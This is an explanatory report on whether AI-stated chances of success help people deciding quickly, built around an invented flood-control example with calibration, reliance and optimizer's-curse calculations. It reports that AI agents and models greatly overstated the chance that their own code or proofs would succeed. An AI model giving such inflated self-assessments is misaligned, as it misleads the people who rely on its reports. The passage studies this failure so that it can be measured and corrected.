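# AI-Generated Options with Stated Chances of Success: Do They Help People Who Must Decide Quickly?

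## What a stated chance of success claims

AI decision-support systems are computer programs that give a person information or advice and leave the decision to that person. They are used in fields from medicine to aviation, and *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists generating courses of action among the tasks that military versions can already assist with. A system that proposes actions can also give each one a *stated success probability*, a number for the chance that the action will achieve a defined result. People who must choose within minutes have the most to gain from this number because they have no time to work out the odds themselves, but they also have no time to check it. Researchers have rarely tested generated options, stated probabilities, a real deadline and trained decision-makers together, so most of the evidence comes from experiments on one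 or two of these parts.

### Three options and two minutes

In this invented example, a river is rising against a weak stretch of embankment. The controller has two minutes to decide, and an AI system presents three options: making a temporary repair, opening a relief gate, or evacuating the district immediately. Losses are in arbitrary units that combine damage, disruption and danger. An option's expected loss is the fixed loss from carrying it out, plus its chance of failure times the loss from failure.

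| Option | Stated chance of success | Fixed cost | Loss if it fails | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: temporary repair | 0.71 | 0 | 100 | 0.29 × 100 = 29 |
| B: relief gate | 0.64 | 5 | 40 | 5 + 0.36 × 40 = 19.4 |
| C: immediate evacuation | (cost is certain) | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Option A has the highest stated chance of success but is the worst of the three. A controller who chooses by that number alone accepts an expected loss about 50% higher than the relief gate's.

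The probability becomes useful once the controller can compare it with the *break-even probability*, the chance of success above which an action is better than the best alternative. For an action with fixed cost F and failure loss L, set against an alternative with expected loss K, it is 1 − (K − F)/L. The repair is better than the gate only if its chance of holding exceeds 1 − 19.4/100, or 0.806, and its stated chance of 0.71 is well below that. The gate is better than evacuation only if its chance of success exceeds 1 − 15/40, or 0.625. Its stated chance of 0.64 is only 0.015 higher, so if the true chance is 0.62, evacuation is the better choice.

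An error of that size does little harm, because at a true chance of 0.62 the gate's expected loss is 20.2, against 20 for evacuating. Each further percentage point of overstatement adds 0.4 to the expected loss, however, and at a true chance of 0.50 a controller who trusted the screen is on average 5 units worse off than one who evacuated. The calculation also treats a certain loss of 20 and a gamble that averages 20 as equally bad. A controller who would accept a higher average loss to avoid any chance of losing 45 should require a chance of success above 0.625.

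Flood managers set such thresholds in practice. *Applying probabilistic flood forecasting in FIM*, a British technical report on flood incident management (FIM), describes three ways of deciding when a forecast probability justifies action. The most basic uses a threshold chosen by judgement and local knowledge, such as 20, 40 or 60 per cent. The second derives the threshold from the costs and benefits of acting. The third and most detailed compares the average impact of the forecast water levels with the cost of the action. According to the accompanying guidance, without such a rule one decision-maker might act on a set of forecasts and another might not.

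### What "0.71 chance of holding" leaves out

Even with the costs supplied, the phrase omits the period and the conditions to which the figure applies. If 0.71 is the chance that the repair holds for six hours, and the risk is the same in every hour, then the chance that it holds for twelve is 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.50. The figure may also apply only if the river peaks at the forecast level and the crew arrives with the right materials.

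A stated chance of success also doesn't show how likely success is if nothing is done. If the embankment had a 0.65 chance of surviving without the repair, the repair would add only six percentage points, which is a much weaker case for sending people onto a failing bank than 0.71 suggests. The table above includes the loss on failure only because the example supplies it. A controller who sees only the probability has to guess whether failure means a loss of 40 or 100.

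The screen shows the same 0.71 however much evidence supports it. The figure could come from 5 successes in 7 earlier repairs or from 710 in 1,000. A standard 95% interval runs from roughly 0.36 to 0.92 for the small sample and from 0.68 to 0.74 for the large one. A language model may also have produced the figure as text, without using any count of repairs.

### Accurate numbers and useful numbers

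If the controller opens the gate on a stated 0.64 chance of success and it fails, the failure does not prove the number wrong. *Forecast verification*, a guide by the World Meteorological Organization's Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, explains that a single probabilistic forecast is hard to verify. Testing the probabilities requires a set of forecasts and their outcomes. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When the numbers are well calibrated, about 71% of the cases given 0.71 succeed. *Overconfidence* means the stated probabilities are systematically higher than the observed success rate. *Discrimination* is how well the numbers separate cases that succeed from cases that fail.

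Suppose a flood service has records of twenty earlier gate openings, ten on a slowly rising river and ten on a fast-rising one, and tests three AI systems on them.

| | Gates that worked | Sorting system | Flat system | Inflated system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow river (10 cases) | 7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Fast river (10 cases) | 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Discrimination (0.5 = none, 1 = perfect) | | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
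| Brier score (0 = perfect) | | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The discrimination figure is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher number than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The *Brier score* is the average squared distance between the stated probability and what happened, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (stated probability − outcome)²

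A gate given 0.7 adds 0.09 to the sum of squared errors if it works and 0.49 if it fails. Brier (1950), who worked at the US Weather Bureau, introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He wanted a measure that forecasters could not improve by stating chances they did not believe. A forecaster who states only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them gets a worse score. Brier's version added the errors for rain and for no rain, so its values are double those in use today. On that scale, his ten example forecasts scored 0.19, while stating the base rate of 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42.

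The flat system in the table always states the base rate, the overall share of successes. It is perfectly calibrated, since ten of the twenty gates given 0.5 worked, but it is useless for ranking, because a gate on a slow river and a gate on a fast one receive the same number. The inflated system has the same Brier score for a different reason. The score equals calibration error, minus *resolution* (how far the success rates of the groups differ from the overall rate, which is closely related to discrimination), plus the unavoidable uncertainty of the outcomes. That is 0 − 0 + 0.25 for the flat system and 0.04 − 0.04 + 0.25 for the inflated one. Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical adjustment can in principle always correct calibration but cannot improve resolution. Subtracting 0.2 from every figure turns the inflated system into the sorting system, but no subtraction can make the flat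 system useful for ranking, because every gate would still receive the same number.

The three systems' scores don't measure how useful they are to the controller. In the choice between opening the gate and evacuating, the break-even probability is 0.625. The sorting system leads the controller to open the gate on slow rivers, at an expected loss of 17, and to evacuate on fast ones, at 20, for an average of 18.5. The flat system leads to evacuation every time, at 20. The overconfident inflated system leads to the same choices as the sorting system, because its 0.9 is above the break-even probability and its 0.5 is below it. If evacuation costs 26 instead, the break-even probability drops to 0.475. The inflated system's 0.5 is now above it, so the controller opens the gate on fast rivers, at a true expected loss of 33. Overconfidence does harm when it moves a stated chance across the break-even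 probability, which depends on the user's costs.

The working group also warns that pooling many cases in records like these can hide differences between them. A system that is well calibrated over a year of ordinary high water may be badly overconfident during a rare large flood.

### Following advice and refusing it

A person can fail to use an accurate estimate or be misled by an inaccurate one. *Automation bias* is following a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission). Kahn and colleagues use these established names. The controller makes an error of commission by opening the gate because that option tops the list, although a crew has just radioed that the gate is jammed. Overlooking a second leak that the system did not mark would be an error of omission.

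*Algorithm aversion* is rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have been better. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output. That output identified the aircraft but did not give the odds that any action would succeed. *The boy who cried wolf*, by Roulston and Smith, shows how to calculate the expected cost when people sometimes ignore warnings. If people act on a warning with probability q, protection costs C, and those without protection lose L with probability p, the expected cost after a warning is qC + (1 − q)pL. With C at 20, L at 100 and p at 0.5, full compliance costs 20, and compliance of 60% costs 32.

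*Appropriate reliance* is commonly defined as following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, although *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that the literature has not defined the term well. To measure it, researchers need to know what the person would have done alone, because someone who agrees with correct advice may already have had the same idea. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore record a decision before the advice and another after it, and count only the cases where the person and the AI first disagreed. In those cases, a person who starts out wrong can switch to correct advice or stay wrong, and one who starts out right can reject wrong advice or follow it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which sets out this scheme, calls the last of these outcomes over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From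 Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies, of which 20 used a similar sequence of decisions. Twenty of the 22 also used novices, which limits what they can show about a flood controller.

The common definition has a serious flaw when applied to success probabilities. An action with a true 0.64 chance of success fails 36 times in 100. If the controller opens the gate on good odds and it fails, a researcher who scores advice by its outcome will record over-reliance, though the decision was sound. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) make a general version of this criticism in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own, and appropriate reliance as the level a rational decision-maker with the same information would show. They measure mistakes by the payoff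 lost, and separate the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss from following it in the wrong cases. On this view, choosing the gate at a true 0.62 is barely a mistake, while choosing the repair at 0.71 is a large one even if the repair holds. When the advice is an action with a stated chance of success, "right" has to mean the best option given the information available.

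### Confidence in an answer and the chance that an action works

*AI confidence* is the system's stated chance that its answer or classification is correct. It can look like a stated chance of success on the screen, but it measures something different. For example, the flood system might use drone photographs to classify a wet patch on the embankment as surface seepage, with a confidence of 0.92. If the patch is seepage, the repair has a 0.75 chance of holding. If water has cut a channel through the bank, the chance is 0.25. The repair's overall chance of success is then 0.92 × 0.75 + 0.08 × 0.25, or 0.71. Similarly, a system might report 0.95 confidence that the relief gate is the best option, even though the gate would fail more than a third of the time.

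Most experiments concern AI confidence or a bare answer. Studies of reliance on AI, which multiplied from about 2020, typically use models that predict a discrete label, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). People in these studies decide whether to believe a claim about something already settled. If both kinds of error are equally bad, they can simply follow the machine when it is more likely to be right than they are. No rule that simple works for the three flood options, because the probabilities mean little until someone has multiplied them by the losses. Results on AI confidence therefore apply only partly to success probabilities.

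Two comparisons can show whether a stated chance of success helps. The first compares the same person's performance with and without AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. Performance generally improved with AI, but the study also found an automation bias rate of about 7%, which counts correct judgements that wrong advice overturned. The experts worked under time pressure on half the images, but they received a single estimate rather than a choice of actions with stated chances of success. Guo and colleagues use a second, stricter comparison, between the person with AI and whichever performs better alone, the person or the AI.

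The other comparison gives the same person the same advice without the number. Suppose that controllers average a loss of 26 unaided, 21 with a ranked list of options, and 22 with the list and its probabilities. The list helped and the probabilities did slight harm, but comparing only the 26 with the 22 would make the probabilities look helpful. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) makes a similar comparison, with explanations in words instead of probabilities. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 with another, but there was no sign that they made people better at telling good advice from bad. Participants corrected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance, and the explanations' effect on whether people followed the advice did not measurably depend on whether it was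 correct.

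## Where the number comes from and how accurate it is

A controller who sees "0.71 chance of holding" can't tell from the screen how the system produced the number. It could be the share of successful runs in a computer simulation, the output of a model trained on earlier repairs, the share of AI answers that agree, or a number a language model wrote in its reply. These measure different things, and some are not chances of success.

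### Runs of a simulator

A flood simulator models the river and the embankment, draws uncertain quantities such as peak level and soil strength at random, and computes whether the repair holds. If it holds in 71 of 100 runs, the system reports 0.71. With so few runs, this figure varies by chance. Its standard error is √(0.71 × 0.29 / 100), or about 0.045, so the usual 95% interval (1.96 standard errors in each direction) is 0.62 to 0.80. With 10,000 runs, the interval narrows to between 0.70 and 0.72.

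Both intervals are for the result the simulator would give after an unlimited number of runs, so they don't account for errors in the simulator itself. If the program is set up with sandbags that seal better than real ones, 10,000 runs will give a very precise but inaccurate estimate of the real chance of success.

Robotics researchers can measure this error because they can set the same task in simulation and in reality. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every control program succeeded more often in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. When paired attempts had different outcomes, the simulated robot succeeded in 57 cases and the real robot in 10. One program put an object in a bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of nine real ones. Real success on the bin tasks was low largely because the real plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated one and easier to push aside. Comparisons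 between programs did carry over to reality, so the simulator was more reliable for ranking programs than for estimating their chances of success.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) examines whether combining a small number of real trials with many simulated ones can support valid conclusions. A simple version of the idea is to simulate some cases whose real outcome is known, then subtract the average difference from the simulated success rate. Suppose the flood service simulates 30 past repairs, and 21 hold in the simulator but only 15 held in reality. The simulator overestimates the success rate by 20 percentage points, so an estimate of 0.71 is corrected to 0.51. This correction is uncertain. If simulation and reality disagreed in ten of the 30 cases, eight in one direction and two in the other, the 95% interval for the corrected figure runs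 from about 0.32 to 0.70, and more simulated runs will hardly narrow it.

### A model trained on past cases

A statistical model fitted to past records estimates the chance of success from how often an action succeeded in similar cases. The model can compare cases only on the features that someone recorded, so its estimate doesn't show how other factors affect the outcome. The estimate's accuracy is also hard to check because doing so requires many comparable cases.

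Suppose the system states 0.71 for a certain kind of repair and the true rate is 0.60. The number of cases needed to detect the difference is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.71 × 0.29) + 0.84 × √(0.60 × 0.40)) / (0.71 − 0.60)]² ≈ 140

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, which rejects an accurate 0.71 one time in twenty. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it detects a true rate of 0.60 four times in five. A service that carries out six such repairs a year would need more than 23 years of records, and by then its equipment, its embankments and probably the AI system would have changed. Smaller errors are practically undetectable, since distinguishing the relief gate's stated 0.64 from its break-even probability of 0.625 would take about 8,000 gate openings.

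### Agreement among models or samples

Some systems put the same question to a language model many times, or to several models, and report the share of answers that agree. If 71 of 100 answers recommend the repair, the 0.71 measures how consistently the model recommends it. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that this consistency is not the probability of being correct, although the two rose together in its tests.

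When an action's outcome is uncertain, agreement among the model's answers can differ from the chance of success even if the model is perfect. If the repair has a true 0.71 chance of holding, the best answer to "Will it hold?" is yes. A perfect model would answer yes every time, so the screen would show 100% agreement even though the repair would fail 29 times in 100.

The other hidden error is a mistake that several models share. If five models are each right 71% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 85% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is right only 71% of the time, and their agreement adds nothing. Language models' errors tend to overlap, though not completely. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same answer, and that errors were more strongly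 correlated among more accurate models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In that study, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

A single model can repeat its own mistake just as reliably. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that participants in a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4.1 models. On difficult four-option science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 40 of 50 attempts in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent and slightly more accurate. In an exploratory check of three Claude models, including Opus 4.7, the most consistent model was also overconfident.

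### A probability written in words

A language model asked for a chance of success will give one. The number often carries some information, but tests are needed to show how much, and whether options rated 0.71 succeed about 71% of the time. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, goes a little too far in arguing that the number is just more text because training teaches a model how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they do.

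The test closest to a stated success probability comes from software. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had AI agents write code for 100 programming tasks, and asked agents built on the same models for the chance that the work would succeed. These are the averages after the second agent had reviewed the finished code:

| Model | Average stated chance | Actual success rate | Discrimination (0.5 = none) |
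|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The numbers were far too high and barely separated good code from bad. Estimates made before any work began tended to separate them slightly better (0.62, 0.53 and 0.64), although with 100 tasks those differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution draws attention away from the task's difficulty. Ratings were too high whichever model wrote the code and whichever model rated it, so favouritism towards a model's own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. GPT-5.2-Codex did rate its own code higher than other models' code, but Gemini rated GPT's code higher than its own.

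The models were usually wrong even when they all agreed. Before the work began, all three made the same pass-or-fail prediction on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the reviewing agents were told to look for bugs before giving a number, the models agreed on only 44% of the tasks, but 38% of their shared predictions were correct.

### Measuring the error and correcting it

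The usual summary of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). An analyst sorts the stated probabilities into bands, takes the gap between the average stated probability and the observed success rate in each band, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average stated probability in band b − success rate in band b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in band b and N is the total number of cases. The figures for an example come from a study of research mathematics, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve, and state a probability for each. They then ran the model on all 100 between 12 August and 1 September 2026. After they removed problems that were already solved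 or badly formulated, 87 remained.

| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated | Solved | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 0.048 | 0.477 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 0.053 | 0.568 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 0.176 | 0.548 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.450 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.900 |

The weighted average of the gaps is 0.513. In the band that contains 0.71, the model solved fewer than one problem in five. Its numbers were still useful for ranking, with a discrimination of 0.714, and it solved the 17 problems it rated at 0.75 or higher about three times as often as the rest. Part of the gap may arise because the model kept only problems it rated highly, and so may have selected those it had overrated. Khaitan and colleagues also caution that some problems shared a method of proof, and that the model did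 not work to a fixed budget.

Expected calibration error (ECE) also has weaknesses. It depends on how the analyst draws the bands, and errors in opposite directions cancel within a band. It also rises by chance when there are few cases. A perfectly calibrated system that always states 0.7 will show an average error of about 0.11 when tested on ten cases. ECE can also be zero for a system that cannot rank anything, such as the flat system in the earlier gate example.

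Known miscalibration is often easy to correct. *Recalibration* uses past cases to fit a rule that converts stated numbers into observed frequencies. *Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), by a constant. With a constant of 2, a stated 0.90 becomes 0.75 and a stated 0.71 becomes 0.61. This pulls every number towards 0.5 but never past it, so it could not have repaired the mathematics estimates, where 0.72 should have been about 0.18. *Platt scaling* can also shift all the log-odds up or down, and *isotonic regression* fits a rising step function of any shape.

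In the programming study, Platt scaling cut GPT-5.2-Codex's expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. Discrimination was still 0.58, so the corrected estimates would mostly lie close to the overall success rate of 35%. An engineer would learn that the agent usually fails, but little about which piece of code to distrust.

### When conditions change

A correction fitted on past data works only while new cases resemble the old ones. Suppose temporary repairs hold on 80% of embankments with minor damage and 35% of those with severe damage. Of the last 100 repairs, crews made 80 on banks with minor damage and 20 on banks with severe damage, so 64 + 7 = 71 held. A system with no information about damage shows 0.71 every time, and it is perfectly calibrated on those records. Then a much larger flood arrives, and 80% of the banks have severe damage. The success rate falls to 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8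 × 0.35 = 0.44, but the system still shows 0.71.

Research on language models has found the same pattern. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained one model to assign confidence levels to another model's answers. Its expected calibration error was 0.07 on questions like those in its training data and averaged 0.24 across six other question sets. For a variant with a different training target, the corresponding errors were 0.09 and 0.33.

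### The success rate of actions that people chose

Past success rates can mislead even when conditions stay the same, because people do not choose actions at random. The flood service's records might also cover 100 relief-gate openings:

| Damage | Repairs | Repairs that held | Gate openings | Openings that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 80 | 64 (80%) | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| Severe | 20 | 7 (35%) | 80 | 46 (57.5%) |
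| All | 100 | 71 (71%) | 100 | 64 (64%) |

Overall, the repair looks better than the gate, at 0.71 against 0.64. Yet the gate does better both when the bank has minor damage and when the damage is severe. The totals are misleading because past controllers mostly repaired banks in fair condition and opened the gate when damage was severe. Damage is a *confounder* because it influenced both the choice of action and the outcome.

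The success rate among repairs that people chose is therefore a different quantity from the chance of success if someone orders a repair now. To estimate the second from these records, an analyst takes the success rate at each level of damage and weights it by how common that level is among all the cases:

P(success if we do a) = Σ P(success | a, damage) × P(damage)

Half of the 200 cases had minor damage, so the estimated chance of success is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.35, or 0.575, for the repair and about 0.74 for the gate. A controller who knows the damage can use the row for that level of damage instead. With the losses from the opening example, the expected loss on a bank with minor damage is 9 for the gate and 20 for either evacuation or the repair. With severe damage, it is 22 for the gate, 20 for evacuation and 65 for the repair.

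Recalibration does not help, because 0.71 is already the correct frequency for repairs that people chose. The adjustment works only if the records contain the confounder. If crews judged a bank by how the ground felt underfoot and never wrote it down, no calculation on the records can remove the influence of that judgement. The service would need a deliberate experiment, or cases in which something unrelated to the bank's condition decided the action, such as which crew was nearby. A simulator avoids this problem because it applies the repair to every simulated bank, but it brings back the modelling error.

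### Predictions that change the outcome

When people act on a prediction, it affects the outcome. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model used this way can harm people while its measured accuracy improves. In the paper's example, a hospital wants to give fewer cancer patients palliative radiotherapy, which has side effects. It builds a model to predict six-month survival and gives the treatment only to patients with a good outlook. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond best to radiation.

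In an invented example, half of 100 patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70% of these survive six months with or without treatment. Among the other half, 40% survive with treatment and 20% without it. When everyone is treated, 55 patients survive and the model's discrimination is 0.65. When the second half is no longer treated, only 45 survive and discrimination rises to 0.75. The model looks better although ten more patients have died, because the patients with the worse prediction now do much worse than the others.

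A calibration check would reveal this change, since the model still gives 0.40 for a group in which 20% survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the setting they study, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction was useless for the treatment decision, because using it did not change the outcomes. Accuracy can also fall because a model's use improved outcomes. If a flood service reinforces every bank to which a model gives a poor chance of surviving, many of those banks will survive and the model's predictions will look too pessimistic.

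The harm becomes harder to see when engineers retrain the model on the new outcomes. The radiotherapy model would then give 0.20 for fast-growing tumours, which would be accurate for patients who no longer receive treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar loop with ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. If doctors withhold ECMO from patients with a predicted survival below 10%, and that group includes stem-cell transplant recipients, the recipients' survival may worsen. Nobody would find out whether later improvements in the technology could have helped them. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, though this would leave less data to learn from.

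*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) sets out four conditions for a prediction to be self-fulfilling: people find it credible, they use it, their use of it affects the outcome, and the predicted outcome then comes about. All four could easily hold when a hurried controller is working from an AI ranking. If the system gives repairs on sandy banks a low chance of success and controllers stop attempting them, there will be no new results to correct the number.

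### Language models' record in 2026

When GPT-4 appeared in 2023, most of the evidence on calibration came from trivia and exam questions. Tests from 2026 cover newer models and harder kinds of uncertainty, and the results vary widely by model and task.

On multiple-choice questions, the best models now do about as well as a careful person. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished questions to 15 models and asked for an answer with a probability. Some questions were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had Brier scores of 0.103 (lower is better), and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had 0.105. Guessing at random and stating 25% each time would score 0.1875 on average. Five of the 15 models did worse, including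 Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest, which scored 0.367. These scores measure AI confidence, and the human comparison is rough because it relies on a single volunteer.

Forecasts of real events are closer to the controller's problem, because the outcome has not happened yet. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) asked AI agents 287 yes-or-no questions as of 1 July 2026 and let them search only for material published before that date. GPT-6 Astra had an expected calibration error of 0.058 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.110, although the two were almost equally accurate. Calibration therefore has to be measured separately for each model.

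The same agents were far from reliable. GPT-6 Astra's Brier score was about 0.17 (lower is better), while answering 0.5 to every question would score 0.25. On about a quarter of the questions, the eight models did worse on average than a constant 0.5, with or without research. Research accounted for much of their skill, since GPT-6 Astra scored about 0.21 without searching. An agent with two minutes to produce options may not have time for much of that research.

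In three studies, language models working alone did no better than markets or other external forecasts. Wang and colleagues found the leading agents about as accurate as the market on the 54 questions that had a market price. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), none of four models beat the betting market's Brier score, and all four picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), which used 4,974 questions, the best language model alone scored 0.095, worse than the 0.076 scored by an external forecast recalibrated on earlier data. Combining the two improved on the external forecast by about 3%.

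The errors on public events are much smaller than the errors of 0.3 to 0.5 in the programming and mathematics studies, though the models and tasks differ too much for a clean comparison. But in both of those studies the model was estimating whether its own kind of work would succeed, as a system does when it proposes an action and then rates it.

### What training rewards

Part of the overconfidence comes from the way developers train and test language models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this kind of grading. A model tuned to such tests learns to guess, and its score doesn't depend on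 the confidence level in its answer.

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training on text, but much less so after reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model receives rewards for its outputs.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target t, give one point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know", and deduct t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a model with probability p of being right answers, its expected score is p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With a target of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, and an answer with a 0.71 chance of being right has an expected score of 0.71 − 0.29 × 3, or −0.16. The target works like the controller's break-even probability. This scoring teaches a model when to answer, but doesn't require it to state its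 probability of being right.

Damani and colleagues reward the number directly. In their method, *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards*, the model gives an answer and a confidence q, and its reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier penalty. If an answer has a 0.71 chance of being correct, stating 0.71 earns 0.504 on average and stating 1 earns 0.42. With an honest confidence the expected reward is p², which grows with p, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Not every scoring rule has this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer that has a 0.5 chance of being right earns −0.19 on average even with an honest confidence, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0. The model would do better to be wrong on purpose.

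The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. With ordinary right-or-wrong rewards, its accuracy was 63.0% and its expected calibration error was 0.37. With the calibration reward, its accuracy was 62.1% and the error was 0.03. On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.46 with ordinary rewards and 0.21 with the calibration reward. The improvement is large, but an average error of 0.21 is still too big for a decision that depends on the difference between 0.71 and 0.60.

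A second experiment gives less reason to expect the benefit to transfer. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) trained a version of the same model with a Brier-based reward. The calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.16 on familiar kinds of question, but it barely changed on school mathematics problems from outside the training data, going from 0.32 to 0.33. Discrimination on those problems improved from 0.54 to 0.67, so the numbers became better for ranking answers but still weren't believable as probabilities. Newer variants such as *RL-ARC* (2026) also use the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

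All of these methods need a known outcome for every number they reward. Question sets supply thousands of known outcomes, but a flood service has only a handful of comparable cases a year, and it learns the outcome only of the option the controller chose.

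## How generating and ranking options distorts the odds

Even when a system's estimates are right on average for every option, ranking the options by those estimates can mislead. Every estimate contains some error, and the top-ranked option is likely to be one whose chances were overestimated, so someone who picks it should expect it to do worse than estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

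### Why the top number is too high

Call an option's true chance of success μ and its estimate V, and assume each estimate is right on average. If the system ranks option s first and option b is really the best, then s must have had at least as high an estimate as b. Therefore

E[V_s] ≥ E[V_b] = μ_b ≥ E[μ_s]

where E means the average over many such lists. The top option's average estimate is at least as high as its average true chance, and the two are equal only if errors never push the best option out of first place.

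The highest estimate in a list can be well above that option's true chance of success. Suppose five options each have a true chance of 0.60, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.10, so about two thirds of them fall within 0.10 of the truth. The largest of five such errors averages 1.163 standard deviations, so the highest estimate averages 0.60 + 1.163 × 0.10, or about 0.716. With 20 options, the multiplier is 1.867 and the highest estimate averages 0.787. The highest estimate is below 0.60 only if every error is negative, which happens on average once in 32 lists of five and about once in a million lists of 20.

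If a controller recorded one option's estimate every day, the estimates would average 0.60. But the controller acts on that option only on days when it ranks first, and on those days its estimate is usually too high.

Choosing among five equally good options does harm only when people compare the winner with something outside the list. Suppose the five options are different ways of opening the relief gate, with the costs from the opening example. Each has a true chance of success of 0.60, below the break-even probability of 0.625, so the controller should evacuate. Yet 92% of the time at least one of the five estimates will be above 0.625, compared with 40% for a single option. At a stated chance of 0.716, opening the gate seems to have an expected loss of 16.4, less than the 20 for evacuation, but its true expected loss is 21.

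The effect shrinks when the options really differ. Smith and Winkler (2007) published corrected figures for three options after a reader found an error in their simulation. Scaled to an estimation error of 0.10, they are:

| Gap between the true chances | Top option is really the best | Average overstatement of its chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.085 |
| 0.02 | 42% | 0.084 |
| 0.10 | 73% | 0.054 |
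| 0.20 | 92% | 0.021 |
| 0.30 | 98% | 0.007 |

The original paper had estimated the overstatement at only 0.022 for a gap of 0.10. When the true chances are two percentage points apart, the order of the list is only slightly better than random.

A system that hides options below a minimum stated chance creates the same problem without ranking anything. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyzes this problem in AI systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the ones that measure well. If the system keeps a change that measured as an improvement but is actually harmful by one standard deviation of the measurement error, the measurement overstates the change's effect by 1.53 standard deviations on average. In the flood example, an option with a true chance of 0.60 would pass a display cut-off of 0.70 only 16% of the time, and when it did, its stated chance would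 average 0.75.

### Shrinking the estimate

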